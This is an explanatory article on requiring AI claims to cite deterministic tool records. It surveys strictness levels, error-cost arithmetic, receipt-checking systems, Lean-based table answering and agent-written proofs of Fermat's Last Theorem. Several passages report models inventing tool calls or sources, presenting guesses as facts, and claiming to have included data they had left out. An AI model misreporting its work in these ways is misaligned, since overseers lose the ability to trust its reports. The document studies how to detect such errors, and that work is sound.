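# What is lost when an AI may assert only what a deterministic tool output supports

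## The rule, its strictness levels and how its cost is measured

Large language models write fluently whether or not they have grounds for what they write, and some of it is false. One response is to stop letting the model decide what reaches the reader. In the strict form of this approach, an AI system may state a claim only if the claim cites the recorded output of a deterministic tool, such as a database query, a calculator or a proof checker.

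Developers have built versions of this rule for official statistics, questions about tables and assistants that handle email. The rule blocks some false statements, but it also blocks some true ones. People most often expect the AI to lose inference, synthesis and judgement. How much is actually lost depends on questions that the one-sentence version of the rule leaves open, mainly what counts as a tool, how far a claim may depart from a tool's output, and how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

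### Assertions, tools and records

An assertion is a claim that something is the case. *Assertion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes it from questions, wishes and commands, and from what a speaker communicates without saying it. For example, "The company raised its prices and sales fell" asserts two facts, but most readers will also infer that the price rise caused the fall. Software that checked only assertions could find evidence for both facts and approve the sentence without checking the causal claim. It could also miss the question "Why did sales fall?", which presupposes that sales fell without asserting it.

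The rule treats any declarative sentence that the system releases as true as an assertion. This definition applies whether or not software can assert anything in the philosophical sense, which philosophers dispute. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that language models cannot yet do so, because the people they interact with cannot sanction them for breaking the norms of assertion.

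A deterministic tool is a program that always returns the same output for the same input. Each call leaves a tool record that states which tool ran, its input and its output. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes an assistant whose tool records also include the time of the call and a cryptographic signature. Ordinary software around the model makes the call and signs the record with a key that the model cannot access, so the model cannot forge a record of a call that never happened.

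A signature alone may not be enough to support a claim. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) tested which kinds of record could settle 12 claims from evaluations of AI agents. A generic signed receipt settled none, because it left out the inputs, the protocol or other evidence that each claim depended on. A fuller record settled all 12. Likewise, a signed "108" is of little use to anyone who cannot see which table it came from, which quarter it covers, and whether someone had already subtracted refunds.

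A citation is the pointer from a claim to its tool record. The gate is the software that releases a claim if the cited records support it and withholds it otherwise. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) tests support by putting "according to" and the source in front of the claim and checking whether the sentence still holds. If no supported claim is available, the system declines to answer, which is called abstention.

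### Why repeatable does not mean true

Microsoft Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Microsoft's support page *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* traces the mistake to Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet program whose date system Excel adopted. Excel makes the mistake every time, on every machine, so its output passes any test of determinism. A gate that accepted Excel's calendar as evidence would allow the false claim that February 1900 had 29 days, with a valid citation.

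Determinism here means that an auditor can run the tool again and get the same answer. A repeated database query may return a different answer if someone has corrected the data since the first run, so the record has to identify the version of the data as part of the input.

The definition also admits a language model set up to give repeatable output, which it was presumably meant to exclude. The randomness in language models' replies is a matter of engineering. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports an experiment that sampled 1,000 replies to one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model was set always to pick its most likely next word, yet it produced 80 different replies. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions affects the result, and on a shared server that order varied with how many other requests the machine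 was handling. After the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix slowed the model somewhat. In a separate test, a batch of 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, built a serving system with a machine-checked proof of determinism. They compared the raw scores from which a model picks its next word, across seven models and several ways of scheduling the work, and all 5,488 comparisons matched to the last bit. They note that a system can satisfy their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output.

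A model served in this way is a deterministic tool by the definition above. The bare rule would therefore let a system ask a second copy of the model whether demand is weakening, store the reply as a tool record and cite it. The obvious remedy is to name the approved tools in the rule. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) does this for a system that answers questions about tables. Its tools are a fixed set of queries, such as cell lookups and filtered totals, and only the software that runs them can create evidence. Much of the restriction that the word "deterministic" seems to impose comes from the list of approved tools.

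### Four strictness levels

The strictness level sets how close a claim must stay to its record. For example, if a query on a sales table returns 120 for the first quarter and 108 for the second, the level determines what the system may say about those results.

| Strictness level | What the gate admits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The output, copied exactly | "Q2: 108" |
| Restated | The same information in other words | "Second-quarter sales were 108" |
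| Entailed | Anything that must be true if the outputs are true | "Sales fell 10%" |
| Labelled inference | A conclusion that goes beyond the outputs, marked as the model's own | "Demand is probably weakening" |

Each level admits everything that the stricter levels admit, so loosening the rule can only add claims. The middle levels follow definitions for cited text from Worledge and colleagues, whose study also had people rate answers of each kind. A restatement requires that the cited material and the sentence imply each other. Entailment requires only that the cited material imply the sentence. For example, "Sales fell 10%" follows from sales figures of 120 and then 108, but it doesn't imply those figures.

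Even restating a tool's output involves interpretation, because someone must have decided, for example, that the column headed Q2 holds sales and not orders. In Ren's system, people audit these links between table cells and facts about the world in advance. The system's guarantee does not cover links they got wrong or corrupt source data.

Numbers raise a further difficulty because people round them. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank protocol, has separate settings for exact matches, rounded matches, equivalent units such as "K" for thousand, and approximate values marked with a word like "about". Whether a figure passes can depend on the setting. The World Bank's figure for Philippine growth in 2024 is 5.7%. Solatorio gives "6%" as an example of a model misstating it, but later shows a rounding policy under which 6 passes as verified.

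The level that admits entailed claims is useful even though those claims add no new information. The theorems of mathematics are all entailed by their axioms, and a gate at this level can release any theorem for which proof-checking software has accepted a proof. What a gate admits at a given level also depends on its tools. If a calculator is on the approved list and the system feeds it the two sales figures, the calculator's record gives a fall of 10%, and "sales fell 10%" only restates that record. A designer who wants to admit more claims can therefore often add a tool without changing the strictness level.

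A calculator cannot derive demand from two sales figures. A drop in sales from 120 to 108 could reflect a weakening market, but also a stock shortage, an ordinary seasonal dip, or one large customer who ordered in March and not in April. "Demand is probably weakening" is therefore a guess, though perhaps a good one. In Basu's example, the assistant draws "Alice seems worried about the deadline" from Alice's emails and tags it as an inference, and the checking software confirms only that emails from Alice exist. Ren grades evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative, and allows a claim to move down this scale but never up, so a conclusion cannot be graded higher than its weakest premise.

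"Cut prices" is a command, so a rule about assertions, taken literally, would not apply to it. But a gate that exempted commands would be easy to get around, so "Cut prices" should be read as the claim that the company would do better with lower prices. That claim depends on a prediction about customers and a view of the company's goals. Neither is in the table, so no level stricter than labelled inference allows the claim.

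### Released text or every reasoning step

A rule can apply only to the text that reaches the reader or also to the model's reasoning, and the difference is large. If it covers only released text, the model is free to guess. For example, it can suppose that demand has weakened, query orders by region to check, drop the idea if orders are steady, and release only what the records support. Unsupported guesses are useful here because they determine which query to run next.

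If every reasoning step needed a tool record, this search would stop at the supposition. One could reply that supposing is not asserting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gottlob Frege with the point that a person who asserts "if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not asserted that it is raining. A rule could therefore exempt hypotheses and still require evidence for any step that the model treats as established.

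Real systems are less strict than the phrase "every step" suggests. Solatorio's protocol checks numbers when they are displayed, after the model has finished writing. A number that fails the check can still appear, but without the mark that verified numbers carry. Ren's system does check each step from tool outputs to answer, using Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs), but only the finished argument has to pass. The model may propose several faulty proofs before one passes, and if it runs out of attempts, the user sees an abstention.

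### Silence, computation and the reader's time

The most visible loss under the rule is the true and useful claims that never appear. Counting them takes some care because the usual measures of citation quality don't measure omissions. For example, coverage is the share of sentences fully supported by their cited sources. An answer with a single, fully supported sentence has 100% coverage even if it omits everything the reader wanted to know.

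The rule also requires extra computation, though often only a little. Basu found that checking claims against signed records took under 15 milliseconds per response. Repeated attempts at a formal proof take far more computation, as do designs in which the model must run new queries to support sentences it would otherwise have written without them.

The remaining burden falls on readers. A verbatim gate shows only 120 and 108, so readers must do the subtraction themselves, which is trivial for two numbers but takes a day for a few thousand. Looser levels spare readers this work, but readers must then check whether the sentence follows from its source. Worledge and colleagues found that this check took people up to three times as long as answers moved away from their sources' wording.

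### Gross loss, net loss and the break-even point

Gross loss is the number of true claims that the gate withholds. On its own, this number makes any gate look bad, because gates are meant to withhold claims. Net loss is gross loss minus the value of the errors that the gate prevented.

Take an invented case. A model produces 100 claims, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. The gate releases 60 of the right ones and 1 of the wrong ones. The gross loss is 30 true claims, a third of everything the model got right, and the gate has stopped 9 errors. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many right claims a single wrong one cancels. Call that number c. With the gate, the output is worth 60 − c. Without it, the output is worth 90 − 10c. The gate is worth having when

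60 − c > 90 − 10c,

that is, when 9c > 30, or c is above about 3.3. This is the break-even error cost. If a wrong claim cancels just one right claim, the gate causes a net loss of 21. If it cancels five, the gate comes out 15 ahead.

The break-even cost is the number of true claims withheld divided by the number of errors prevented. Suppose a better model gets 98 claims right and 2 wrong, and the gate still withholds a third of the right claims and nine tenths of the wrong ones. It then withholds about 33 true claims to prevent fewer than 2 errors, and the break-even cost rises to about 18. As models improve, a gate therefore has to withhold a smaller share of true claims or be used only where errors are very harmful.

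True claims differ in value, but the sum weights them equally. A reader who has 120 and 108 loses very little when the gate withholds "sales fell 10%", but may lose a good deal when it withholds a correct diagnosis of why. The sum also leaves out any harm from silence beyond the missing claim. Often the person still needs the answer and has to ask someone else. If all 100 claims answer questions that have an answer, and each of the 39 withheld claims carries an added penalty of 2, the condition becomes 60 − c − 78 > 90 − 10c. The break-even value of c rises from 3.3 to 12.

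### Putting prices on errors

Ordinary tests of language models set c at zero, so a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, and a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state a confidence target and a matching penalty for wrong answers. A target of 50% goes with a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% with a penalty of 9. At a penalty of 9, a guess with a 90% chance of being right scores zero on average. The paper sets aside penalties based on real harm as impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

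*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of 15,000 questions. Half have answers and come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half should be refused because they rest on a false premise or lack necessary information. A right answer or a proper refusal earns 1 point. Refusing a question that has an answer loses 2 points, and a wrong answer loses an amount set for each question.

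To set those amounts, language models picked, from four questions at a time, the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. A statistical model turned the choices into a single scale. The median is set to 2, a convention loosely based on findings that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The mean is 5.1 and the range runs from 0.07 to 104.7, so a single value of c would hide large differences between questions. Rankings by 25 human annotators on a sample of 1,500 questions correlated with the models' rankings at 0.71, which is decent agreement given that people also differ among themselves.

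These prices imply a rule for when to answer. If L is the cost of an error, r the cost of a needless refusal and p the chance of being right, answering an answerable question is worth p − (1 − p)L on average and refusing is worth −r. Answering is therefore the better choice when

p ≥ (L − r) / (1 + L).

When the penalty for refusing, r, is 2, answering requires about 51% confidence on a question with an average penalty for error, and about 97% on the question with the highest. At the median error penalty the threshold is zero, so even a guess with no chance of being right is no worse than a refusal. The ranking of models barely changed for values of r between 0.5 and 4, but it shifted substantially from 16 upwards.

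Lei and colleagues tested 20 models without tools, so the scores measure the models' own decisions to answer or refuse, not the performance of any gate. Those decisions were often poor. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, against 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But it refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, against Gemini's 92%, and its overall score on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1 was 0.73, against Gemini's 0.82. Extra reasoning time made models more accurate but also more likely to answer questions they should have refused. For example, MiMo V2.5 rose from 60% to 74% on answerable questions while its overall score fell from 0.75 to 0.69. Telling models to weigh the consequences of an error before answering gave inconsistent results. These results give some support for putting the decision in separate software, since a model that is good at finding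 answers evidently does not always refuse when it should.

Gemini's caution also kept it from answering a question it had enough information to answer. The question included two short descriptions, each identifying a drink as a cocktail, and asked what kind of alcoholic drink the two had in common. Gemini replied that it could not answer. If those descriptions were on record, a gate set to admit entailed claims would have allowed "cocktail".

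## How software checks each claim against tool records

Before releasing the word "cocktail", a gate would have to establish that it follows from two stored descriptions. People do this at a glance, but software can only compare things already in a comparable form. The simplest designs check whether a few values from each tool output appear in the answer. The most demanding ones translate the whole claim into formal logic and require a proof.

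### Comparing claims with signed receipts

NabaOS, the assistant software that Basu describes, checks claims by comparing values. Suppose a user asks it to check for messages from Alice. The software around the model runs the email search and writes a signed tool record, called a receipt. The receipt includes the number of results and a short list of facts that a fixed routine extracts from the output, such as senders and subject lines. The model sees the search results and the receipt's identifier. It then writes its reply, tagging each factual claim with its kind of evidence and the receipt it relies on.

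The kinds of evidence come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge. A checking program treats each kind differently. The main ones are these:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output | "Alice sent you 3 emails" | The receipt is genuine and its count and facts match |
| Absence | "No emails matched" | The search returned zero results |
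| Outside source | "Reuters expects rates to rise" | The system fetched a page from that source |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried" | The emails behind the inference exist |
| No evidence | An opinion | Nothing; the program flags the claim |

NabaOS then shows the user the reply with a trust level attached. If the reply contradicts its receipts, the standard mode still delivers it but adds a warning. Only the "paranoid" mode, meant for uses such as financial trading, blocks it.

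Basu tested the program on 1,800 scripted replies in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish, after planting an error in 1,200 of them. It caught 91% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean replies. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It caught fewer of the inferences presented as facts (82.3%) and invented web sources (78.4%). Matching text patterns without receipts was faster, at 2 milliseconds, but caught only 35% of the errors and 20% of the invented tool calls.

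These rates describe errors that Basu chose to plant, such as "5 emails" where the tool had returned 3. A program can catch such errors by comparing the number with the stored one, but a paraphrase that subtly distorts what Alice wrote may not contradict anything on the receipt. The method also depends on the model including the required tags. About 92% of replies from Claude models included them, compared with 85% from open-weight models, and NabaOS treated untagged replies as having no evidence.

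How much a 4% false alarm rate matters depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose a deployment blocks every flagged reply, and 100 replies in 1,000 contain an error. At Basu's rates, the gate blocks 91 bad replies and 36 good ones. It is clearly worth having, since it breaks even if an error is only about 0.4 times as harmful as blocking a good reply. If only 10 replies in 1,000 contain an error, the gate blocks 9 bad replies and about 40 good ones, so it breaks even only if an error is more than 4 times as harmful as blocking a good reply.

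Blocking everything without tool evidence would lose more right answers. In Basu's test, replies that rested only on the model's own knowledge were right 71.2% of the time, so a gate that blocked them would withhold about five right answers for every two wrong ones.

### The right number in the wrong place

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that a valid citation or log can be attached to a claim it did not produce. Their receipts therefore link the exact claim to the source passage, the version of the source and the steps that led to the claim. For agents that change things, *Epistemic Guard* (2026) adds a check on when an action happened and how it turned out. If an assistant reports that it has updated a file, the software looks for a receipt from the current turn with matching details. The receipt also distinguishes a call that the software refused to run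 from one that ran and failed.

A bare number leaves out details that a financial claim depends on, such as the year and the direction of change. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 190 wrong answers from AI agents that answer financial questions. Asked whether Walmart or Tesla had the lower concentration ratio, one agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. Another calculated a change of −6 in a bank's pension expense but reported a $6 million increase. A language model, whose classifications no person checked, classified only 2 of the 190 errors as mistakes of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity, and 145 as involving missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. Rerunning the agents' calculations would therefore have caught very few of the errors.

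FinVerify uses a language model to list each number in a claim with its period, unit, company and a quotation from the source. Ordinary software discards any quotation that does not appear in the source, then uses fixed rules to select which checks apply. For example, a comparison needs matching periods, and a ratio needs the standard formula. The software rejects a claim if it can prove a violation and gives no verdict if evidence is missing.

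In a test on agents' answers, 46.8% of which were right, FinVerify reached a verdict on 81.2%. Of the answers it accepted, 76.7% were right, compared with 56.4% of those accepted by a language model acting as judge. On figures that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a machine-readable format, 99.8% of the answers FinVerify accepted were right. Each figure in that format is labelled with its period, unit and accounting category, so the software does not have to rely on a model to interpret them.

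A gate can also reject true claims. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a gate on explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimization program chose the cards, and a language model explained the choice, listing the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim. The gate rejected 80.3% of claims from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 47.9% from Anthropic's larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. It rejected some claims only because it treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. None of Sonnet's claims failed the number check at first. Nearly all of its rejected claims cited the wrong category of evidence, for instance by justifying a card's fee without citing the break-even calculation for that fee.

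When Gupta returned the rejected claims to Sonnet with the error messages, the share that passed rose from 52.1% to 54.3%. But the model also wrote fewer claims, so the number of passing claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67, and the reader got less information. The gate checked only what the model had listed, so it missed any number that appeared only in the prose.

Some designs split the checking between ordinary software and a language model. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), software checks whether an agent called a tool, with which inputs and in what order, while a separate checker based on a language model handles claims that need interpretation. The system can then release claims that exact matching would reject, but their release depends on the model's interpretation.

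### Requiring a proof

Matching also works poorly for claims that combine several outputs, unless a programmer has anticipated the combination. In EG-VAR, Ren's system for answering questions about tables, the model has to supply the missing steps as a formal proof. The system takes five steps, for example, to calculate from a table of Spanish Inquisition tribunals how many more executions, in person and in effigy, Córdoba recorded than Valencia.

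1. The formal claim fixes what counts as an answer. It must equal Córdoba's two execution totals added together, minus Valencia's two.
2. The model requests the four totals. A tool reads the table and returns 17 and 19 for Córdoba, and 2 and 0 for Valencia. The surrounding software records each as an attested value.
3. An audited rule, called a lift, connects each value to the world. The tool attests only that certain cells in rows marked "Córdoba" add up to 17. The lift states that such a sum is the tribunal's number of executions in person.
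4. The model proposes 34 as the answer and writes a proof.
5. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the actual checking, confirms each step, including that (17 + 19) − (2 + 0) = 34. The system then releases the answer with the proof file attached. If no proof passes, it abstains.

Lifts take work to prepare. A single table of country populations needed 63, though each can be reused for every later question of its type about that table. If a question needs an operation that has no lift, the system abstains even when the answer is easy to find. In one case Ren describes, the ungated model called a related operation and gave the right figure, while EG-VAR abstained because it had no lift for the operation its formal claim required.

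The audit of the lifts used in the tests was largely automatic. Claude Sonnet drafted the lifts, an OpenAI model reviewed them, and Lean rejected any that were malformed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults but did not correct individual entries. The "audited" lifts in these results therefore depend mainly on one language model checking another's work.

### What the two theorems guarantee

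Lean accepts whatever follows from a given set of axioms, so a model that could add its own axioms could prove anything. EG-VAR lets the model write only the body of a proof and keeps it from declaring axioms. Ren's first theorem is that a verified answer then rests only on Lean's standard axioms, EG-VAR's own library, the lifts for that table, and values from logged tool calls. A separate program can check the proof file for any other dependency without running the language model again.

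The second theorem establishes that every inference in a verified answer is valid given those axioms. Neither theorem guarantees that the formal claim means the same as the user's question. If the model translates "the top five companies" as "all companies", the kernel will accept a valid proof about the wrong group.

The same restriction on what a proof may use keeps EG-VAR's evidence grades from rising. The only rule that creates "verified" evidence requires an attested value, and the only rule for changing a grade lowers it, for example when data are out of date. Repeating a guess in a later step therefore cannot turn it into a fact. Ren has not yet tested a planned rule that would lower the grade when sources disagree.

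### Results when the formal claim is supplied

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions from TableBench, a public collection of questions about tables. In the first test, the system received a ready-made formal claim for each question, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 only had to find the values and write the proof. All 120 answers matched the reference answers. The same model got 114 right with the same tools but no gate, and 107 without tools.

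The 100% and 95% scores differ by six questions, and the proof checker does not account for all of them. One question asked which "time" had the lowest magnitude in a table that listed both dates and times of day. The formal claim specified the date, so EG-VAR gave the date. The ungated model gave the time of day, which was a reasonable reading but was marked wrong. In other cases the ungated model made clear mistakes, such as counting four parties with more than 10% of the vote when there were three.

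Another of the six looks suspicious for a different reason. The question asked for the total population of regions where the Manchu share exceeds a threshold, and the reference answer was 3,123,625,869. That is more than twice the population of China, where nearly all Manchu people live, so the sum probably counts many people more than once. Ren attributes the ungated model's much smaller answer to a missing filter, but a proof that matches an impossible reference answer is poor evidence that the gate helped.

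The gate had a clearer advantage in a second test. Ren altered tables to contradict what the model already knew, in one case changing Egypt's population to 12 while leaving Yemen's at about 25 million. Asked which country had more people, Sonnet looked up both numbers and answered "Egypt" in all three attempts. It gave the same answer when the question began with "According to the table below". EG-VAR answered "Yemen", because no proof of "Egypt" would pass. Across two sets of 20 comparison questions about altered tables, Sonnet with tools followed the table 16 and 18 times, and EG-VAR all 20 times in both. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also followed the table every time with tools but no gate.

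The gate prevents the model from contradicting its source, even when the source is wrong. Whether following the table is an improvement therefore depends on whether the table is correct. If Egypt's 12 were a typing error, Sonnet's answer would be the useful one.

### When the model writes the formal claim

Users ask questions in ordinary language, so in practice something has to write the formal claim. This translation is called formalization. When Ren gave the job to the model, the share of correct answers fell to 84.2% with Sonnet and 87.5% with Claude Opus, a stronger model. Of the 120 questions, the outcomes were:

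| Outcome | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 101 | 105 |
| A different but defensible reading of the question | 5 | 5 |
| Error in the benchmark itself | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong formal claim, accepted by the kernel | 4 | 2 |
| Kernel rejected the proof; system abstained | 3 | 6 |
| Model failed to produce a formal claim or a proof | 5 | 0 |

The Opus column combines results from Opus and Sonnet. Ren ran Opus only on the nine questions where Sonnet had written a wrong formal claim or failed to finish, and kept Sonnet's results for the other 111. Opus might have done better or worse on those.

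The four wrong formal claims came from ordinary errors. When counting hurricanes in September, Sonnet included only entries that exactly matched "September", missing those such as "September 1979", and got 9 instead of 19. It dropped "top 5" from a question about the average value of the top five oil and gas companies. It also left the Democratic Republic of the Congo out of a question about that country's mountains, although it had written in its notes that it had included the country. In the fourth case, it used league goals instead of total goals and got 6 instead of 7. The ungated model had also answered 6, so the gate certified a mistake that the model was already making.

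The drop from 95% to 84.2% reflects disputes about the questions as well as the effect of the gate. If the five defensible readings count as correct, Sonnet's gated score rises to 88.3%, and if the two answers affected by benchmark errors also count, it reaches 90%. The ungated score would need the same adjustment, and at least one of its six errors was also a matter of interpretation.

The choice of questions probably makes the loss look smaller than it would be in ordinary use. An automated process had selected the 120 questions as unambiguous and had written a formal claim for each. Most of the questions needed only one tool result. Users would also ask some questions that the system's vocabulary could not express, and the gate would withhold those answers however simple they were.

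The results still allow a rough estimate of how harmful a wrong answer must be for the gate to be worth using. On the generous count, EG-VAR with Sonnet gave 108 acceptable answers, 4 wrong ones and 8 abstentions or failures, while the ungated model gave 114 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The gate therefore lost 6 right answers to avoid 2 errors, so it breaks even if a wrong answer does 3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the ungated model also gets credit for the date question, the gate loses 7 right answers to avoid 1 error, and the ratio rises to 7. On the strict count, the gate gave 11 wrong answers to the ungated model's 6, so it does worse however harmful errors are.

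Different results on one or two questions would change these sums considerably, so they don't support a general rule. They suggest that on clear questions about sound tables, a strong model with good tools makes few errors for the gate to prevent. EG-VAR is more useful when the model tends to override its sources, or when an auditor needs to trace every step.

### Fetching the missing evidence

A gate that finds a claim unsupported can fetch the evidence instead of withholding the claim. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested this on small tables with one entry missing. The instructions defined the missing entry as unknown, not false, and forbade guessing. The model could make one tool call to get the entry. In 33 of 512 first responses, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, still gave a definite answer without checking an entry that could have changed it. In one case its reasoning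 included the possibility that the entry might qualify a second candidate, but the model excluded that candidate because it could not confirm the entry.

Bronder restarted each of the 33 conversations just after the model's answer and added a tool reply. The model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when the reply contained a value that undermined it. When the reply had the same format but no value, the model never changed its answer, so the extra turn alone did not cause the withdrawals.

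In a separate test, Bronder applied an automatic rule to 64 cases that needed the missing evidence. The software tried every permitted value for the missing entry and worked out the right answer for each. If the answers differed and the model had given one anyway, the software made the tool call and gave the model the result. It did this 21 times. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and answers supported by evidence rose from 43 to 64.

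Of the 21 unsupported answers, 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. A gate that withheld all of them would have blocked 11 right answers along with the 10 wrong ones. Fetching the evidence corrected the 10 and kept the 11, but required 21 tool calls and 21 more model responses. In cases like these, querying a database can avoid most of the loss that people associate with a strict gate.

A second model, Google's Gemma 4, made the tool call in all 512 of its first responses and never gave an unsupported answer, so the rule would have had no effect. Unlike most real questions, the tasks also let the software identify exactly which entry was missing and which values it could take. Bronder did not measure how often the rule would cause unnecessary calls in ordinary use.

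*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes a related design for detecting incomplete answers. The software holds a list of the claims that a finished task must include. The agent may stop only when each required claim cites a successful tool call about the right entity, attribute and date, and when repeating the calculation gives the same value. A gate that checked only the sentences in the answer could not detect a missing claim. However, this design requires someone to know in advance what a complete answer contains.

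### Long outputs and duplicate files

Long tool outputs create another gap between what is on record and what the model has read. Many agent systems shorten a long output or save it to a file, and the model must request the rest. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) examined logs from coding agents and found that they never requested the second part of a shortened output. An agent could therefore claim that a search found no other matches and cite a genuine record, even though the part it had not read contained other matches.

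In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required PHREEQC, a deterministic simulator of water chemistry. Each simulation produced a long report, and the agent could also have the simulator write selected results to a second file. When the report came as a file with a table of contents, three OpenAI models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs. In those runs, they usually answered from the second file.

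The report and the agent's own file held the same result, but the agent's file gave more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated the longer figure to 2.750 instead of rounding it to 2.751, and picked the wrong option. Where truncation led to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option in 26 of 35 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

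To rule out other causes, Zhang and colleagues stopped 131 of GPT-5.2's runs just after the first successful simulation. They continued each run once with the report in view and once with the report in a file, and repeated the comparison three times. Average accuracy was 71.2% with the report in view and 61.8% with it in a file. Telling agents that the report was the authoritative source helped, but telling them to round correctly did not. With the instruction about the source, agents that saw the correct value answered correctly about 99% of the time.

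A gate that checked only whether a number came from a deterministic tool would accept either file. One that also checked rounding would reject 2.750, since 2.75065 rounds to 2.751. But some agents based their answers on a different quantity in their own file, such as the logarithm of a chemical activity. To catch this, the gate would need a record of which quantity the question called for. A list of approved tools may therefore need to include the approved output as well.

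### Letting readers open the analysis

Some of these errors are easier for a person to spot than for a gate, if the person can see how the system reached a number. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot for website visit data that makes this visible. The chatbot stores each analysis in a table cell, along with the steps that produced it. It attaches a citation to every data claim in its answer, and the citation can contain arithmetic on several stored values. Readers who hover over a claim see the steps and results in a panel, without program code.

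The main example is the statement that 31.3% of South African mobile users leave between adding an item to the cart and starting the checkout. The panel shows that the chatbot got this figure by subtracting the 36% of these users who reached the checkout from the 67.3% who added an item. The 31.3% is therefore a share of all South African mobile users. Among those who added an item, about 47% left. A reader who took 31.3% as the abandonment rate for shoppers with an item in their cart would seriously underestimate the problem, although the figure and its citation are both correct.

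The citations can also support vaguer language. The chatbot may write that "a substantial proportion" of visitors added an item and cite the 67.3%. Readers can then use the stored number to decide whether "substantial" is fair. A gate that allowed only restated values would remove the phrase.

Law and colleagues tested the citations in two online experiments with 90 participants each. In the first, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people rated those as less accurate with citations than with either program code or no explanation. So the citations seem to have helped people tell correct claims from wrong ones. But each task in the first experiment showed a single statement with its explanation panel, whereas a reader of a long answer has to decide which of many claims to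 check.

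## Mathematics and program code checked by proof software

Mathematical results need much less interpretation than a statistic such as "31.3% of shoppers left before the checkout", where the reader still has to ask which shoppers were counted. Once someone has written a theorem in a formal language, a proof assistant can check every step of its proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

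Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates when it writes proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A bad guess uses computing time but never reaches the reader. EG-VAR has to abstain when it lacks a rule for an operation, but in mathematics a model that lacks a concept can define it, prove the facts it needs and continue. Requiring tool support therefore mostly adds computation and formalization work here, and relatively few answers are lost.

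### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap. Wiles needed a year to close it, partly with Richard Taylor's help. The proof he published in 1995 was 129 pages long.

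Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a research post from September 2026, presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of agents running the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, producing about six billion output tokens (word fragments). The proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean.

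Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, traces the argument to a 1995 account of Wiles's work by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Buzzard leads a separate project at Imperial College London to formalize a more modern proof.

Six billion tokens for 13 million lines is about 460 tokens per line. A line of Lean contains far fewer than that, so most of the output must have been planning, reviewing and failed attempts. The agents also had to prove more than the 129 pages contain, because Wiles could cite earlier results that Mathlib did not yet include. Smaller theorems need much less computation. In another Anthropic experiment, agents on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

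The agents shared the work through Prove2Me, a platform that stores each intermediate theorem with links to the theorems its proof relies on. An agent picks an unproved statement and proves it, assuming the statements it relies on are true. Other agents usually check a statement before anyone tries to prove it, since trying to prove a false one can waste days.

Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning, which contain many mistakes. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false statement. A second agent had found the counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, another agent discovered that it had approved a false statement after cancelling a term on the wrong side of an equation.

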